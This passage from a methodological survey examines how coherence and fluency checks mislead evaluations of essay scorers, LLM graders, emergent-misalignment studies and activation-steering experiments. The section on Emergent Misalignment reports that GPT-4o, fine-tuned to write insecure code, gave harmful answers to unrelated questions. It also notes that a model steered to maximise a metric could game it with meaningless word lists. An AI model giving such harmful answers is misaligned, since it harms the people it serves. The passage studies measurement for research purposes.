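In the combined system, the two networks share word vectors and train together. A shuffled essay keeps its original mark as the scorer's target, but the coherence network's target is 0. The system flags an essay and gives it a mark of 0 if the predicted mark exceeds the predicted coherence by more than a threshold.

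The table gives the agreement with human marks (1 is perfect and 0 is chance) and the share of pairs in which the original essay scored higher than a shuffled one (0.5 is chance).

| Model | Agreement with human marks | Original against its own shuffled copies | Original against all shuffled essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay scorer alone | 0.739 | 0.430 | 0.473 |
| Entity grid | – | 0.718 | 0.706 |
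| Coherence model alone | – | 0.946 | 0.689 |
| Scorer and coherence model together | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.777 |

The scorer alone did worse than guessing, although it agreed well with human marks on ordinary essays. Adding the coherence model brought a large gain, with a small and statistically insignificant loss of agreement. The combined system wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the ordinary essays.

The threshold may explain why the combined system fell well short of the coherence model's 0.946. Farag and colleagues set it at the average gap between mark and coherence among shuffled essays, so roughly half of those essays probably stayed below it. If the system caught half of them and ranked the rest with the same accuracy as before, 0.43, its overall accuracy would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.72. A lower threshold would catch more shuffled essays, and the current one raises so few false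 alarms that a few more seem acceptable.

They also tried training the essay scorer itself to give shuffled essays a 0, but its agreement with human marks on ordinary essays dropped to 0.449, partly because it began to predict too many zeros.

The coherence model was trained on the same kind of damaged text that it later had to detect, a weakness Mohiuddin and colleagues also found in models trained on shuffled news. It would probably be little help in detecting BABEL essays, whose sentences make no more sense in one order than in another. Students also have no reason to shuffle their essays, since shuffling doesn't raise the mark.

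### Scorers built on large language models

Recent essay scorers are often large language models given a marking guide. Such a scorer would probably reject a BABEL essay. Most of the LLM judges that Franca and Tong tried ranked their nonsense generators last, and BABEL's essays are just as obviously meaningless to a reader.

Fluent essays written by language models are a harder test for automated scoring. *AI-generated Essays* (2024), a study from ETS, found limits in e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring system, when AI had written or heavily influenced an essay. It recommends reweighting the existing features and adding new ones that capture deeper thinking.

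*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for the Estonian school-leaving exam and then marked them under a deliberately harsh prompt. Nineteen got the maximum of 27 points, and the other lost one point for spelling. Of 764 student essays, one human marker gave full marks to seven and the other to two, and no essay got full marks from both.

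Some of that difference may be deserved, because GPT-4.1 may well write better exam essays than most teenagers. But the near-perfect scores could also reflect a model's preference for its own style. Telling these explanations apart would require human marks for the same 20 essays. The grader was also lenient with the students, giving them an average of 18.2 points, while the human markers gave them 13.95.

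A related problem occurs in automated peer review. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) found that an LLM's overall scores generally rose after researchers made the papers worse.

The weakness that BABEL exposed has probably shrunk for plain gibberish, though it is more likely to persist for text that is polished but empty or wrong. The graders' full marks for flawed maths solutions suggest this. The Estonian experiment can't settle the question because nobody planted faults in its essays.

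### Coherence cut-offs in misalignment research

The best-known coherence filter in research on model behaviour comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to some open-ended questions unrelated to code.

To measure how often this happened, Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and again for coherence. They dropped answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted a remaining answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment.

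The filter is meant to exclude nonsense that might otherwise count as harmful, such as a snippet of code in response to a question about the model's wishes.

But the reported rate then depends on the cut-off and on what the researchers divide by:

> rate among coherent answers = (answers that are coherent and misaligned) / (coherent answers)
>
> rate among all answers = (answers that are coherent and misaligned) / (all answers)

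Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 have a low alignment score. With invented coherence scores, the rates might come out like this:

| Coherence cut-off | Answers left | Misaligned answers left | Rate among coherent answers | Rate among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20% |
| 50 | 700 | 100 | 14% | 10% |
| 80 | 440 | 40 | 9% | 4% |

The same 1,000 answers give a misalignment rate anywhere from 4% to 20%. A stricter coherence cut-off can only lower the rate among all answers or leave it unchanged, but it can also raise the rate among coherent answers. For example, if 100 answers are misaligned and perfectly coherent, and half of the 900 harmless answers are garbled, removing the garbled answers raises the rate from 10% to 18%.

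Calculating a rate over coherent answers instead of all answers makes little difference if nearly every answer is coherent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported 99% coherence for its new models, against 67% for earlier ones. At 67%, the rate among coherent answers is about one and a half times the rate among all answers. Changing the denominator can therefore reverse the ranking of two models, and readers can check for this only if a study reports the share of answers it dropped.

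The filter also depends on the judge rating coherence separately from harm. If the judge tends to rate harmful answers as incoherent because they are shocking, the filter removes some of the cases the study set out to count. Having people read a sample of the dropped answers would show whether this happens.

### A rubric that contradicted itself

Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, found a problem of this kind in their own scores. They were studying activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it writes to strengthen or weaken some trait. To test whether one component of a steering method, a fitted matrix, affects the output, they generated 480 pairs of responses, using the matrix for only one response in each pair.

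Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the coherence of the responses using a rubric with an instruction to ignore factual correctness. However, the rubric reserved the top score for responses without hallucinations, or invented facts. Hallucination was one of the four traits in the experiment, so a response could get a lower coherence score for showing a trait under study. Using such a rubric to filter responses in a study of hallucination could remove the responses that contain hallucinations.

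The researchers therefore wrote a new rubric that covered only whether a response was intelligible and its ideas were connected, and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescore all 960 responses. This time 872, or 91%, got the top score.

The judge gave nearly every response 100 for coherence, which left little room to detect any effect of the matrix. Across 12 combinations of model and trait, the average difference in coherence was never much more than two points out of 100, and chance could explain all the differences. In seven combinations, every response scored 100. Yet 285 of the 480 pairs differed in wording. The matrix may have had no effect on coherence, or the responses may have differed in ways the judge didn't register.

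The effect of the correction is also unclear, because the judge and the rubric changed together. There were no human ratings to check either set of scores against. Razdan and Balamurugan also note that the new judge occasionally gave different scores to identical inputs.

### Perplexity limits that let loops through

Steering a language model too hard can ruin its text, so researchers often use perplexity to check that the text is still fluent. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) describes how such a check failed. Pletenev tested whether steering could serve as a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies text as machine-written. A watermark is useful only if the text stays readable, so he looked for settings that kept perplexity at no more than 1.15 times that of unsteered text.

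In one setting, which steered the small model Qwen3-1.7B towards formal language, one completion in ten collapsed into a loop such as "The singular and singularly singular singular". Perplexity was still only 1.15 times the original, right at the limit. The detector separated marked from unmarked text almost perfectly, even after a program had paraphrased it, but it was partly detecting the broken text.

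Loops are highly predictable, so they lower the average perplexity and can hide damage in other completions. Suppose unsteered text has a perplexity of 10. If nine completions in ten rise to 14 and the tenth is a loop with a perplexity of 2, averaging the logarithms gives an overall perplexity of about 11.5, which is again 1.15 times the original. The text still passes the check, although the perplexity of the nine readable completions has risen by 40%.

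When Llama-3.1-8B scored the same texts, the ratio was 1.13, so the choice of scoring model didn't cause the result. Some milder settings lowered perplexity to between 0.72 and 0.90 times that of unsteered text, because the model had shifted to more generic phrasing.

Pletenev made two changes. He measured how far perplexity had moved in either direction:

> distortion = |log(perplexity of steered text / perplexity of unsteered text)|

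He also excluded any setting in which more than 5% of the completions were empty or highly repetitive. He counted a completion as highly repetitive if fewer than half of its four-word sequences were distinct. The formal-language setting would have passed on distortion alone, but the repetition rule excluded it. For the other model he tested, a small Llama, it excluded no settings beyond those already excluded by a limit on extreme perplexity.

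Case reports like these show that a failure can happen in ordinary research, to people who weren't trying to produce one, but not how often it happens. Pletenev found the loops because he looked at the texts behind a surprisingly good result, and someone with an unremarkable result might not have looked. To estimate the rate, people would need to reread the outputs from a random sample of published studies.

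### A wider comparison of steering methods

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general picture because it compares many methods. The researchers took four open models, each in a basic version and a version trained to follow instructions, and pushed them towards topics such as carrots or golf by prompting, extra training and three kinds of steering. Including the unmodified models, this made 48 combinations of model and method.

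An LLM judge rated the fluency of the outputs from 0 to 2, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on about 1,200 texts. Across the 48 combinations, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0. A much simpler statistic did far better, with a correlation of 0.81:

> type–token ratio = (different words) / (all words)

Five example texts from the study show what goes wrong. The perplexities are the published ones, and the ratios follow from counting the words.

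| Text | Perplexity | Type–token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", six times over | 4.29 | 0.17 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.58 |
| A sentence about London's population | 14.41 | 1.00 |
| A fairy-tale sentence about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.90 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.86 |

The loop has the lowest perplexity, followed by the very simple text. A grammatical question has the highest, because it is short and puts a familiar word in an unusual place. These examples are illustrations, not a random sample, but the zero correlation comes from the full set of outputs.

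The result seems to contradict the comparison of eight GPT-2 settings, where perplexity ranked the generators much as readers did. This may be because the systems fail differently. When steered models fail, they tend to repeat themselves rather than garble their wording, and some of the most fluent outputs in this study were ornate and therefore hard to predict. A researcher who validates perplexity on one kind of failure can't assume it works on the other.

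The type–token ratio's 0.81 should also be treated with some caution. The judge's instructions listed repetition as a sign of poor fluency, so a statistic that measures repetition was bound to agree with the judge to some extent. The judge also had to disregard coherence with any wider context, so the result doesn't show whether the texts made sense as a whole.

Macocco and colleagues suggest that steering methods might improve if they also maximised the type–token ratio. The ratio is a useful statistic, but a model steered to maximise it could reach the highest value, 1, by listing unrelated words without repeating any.
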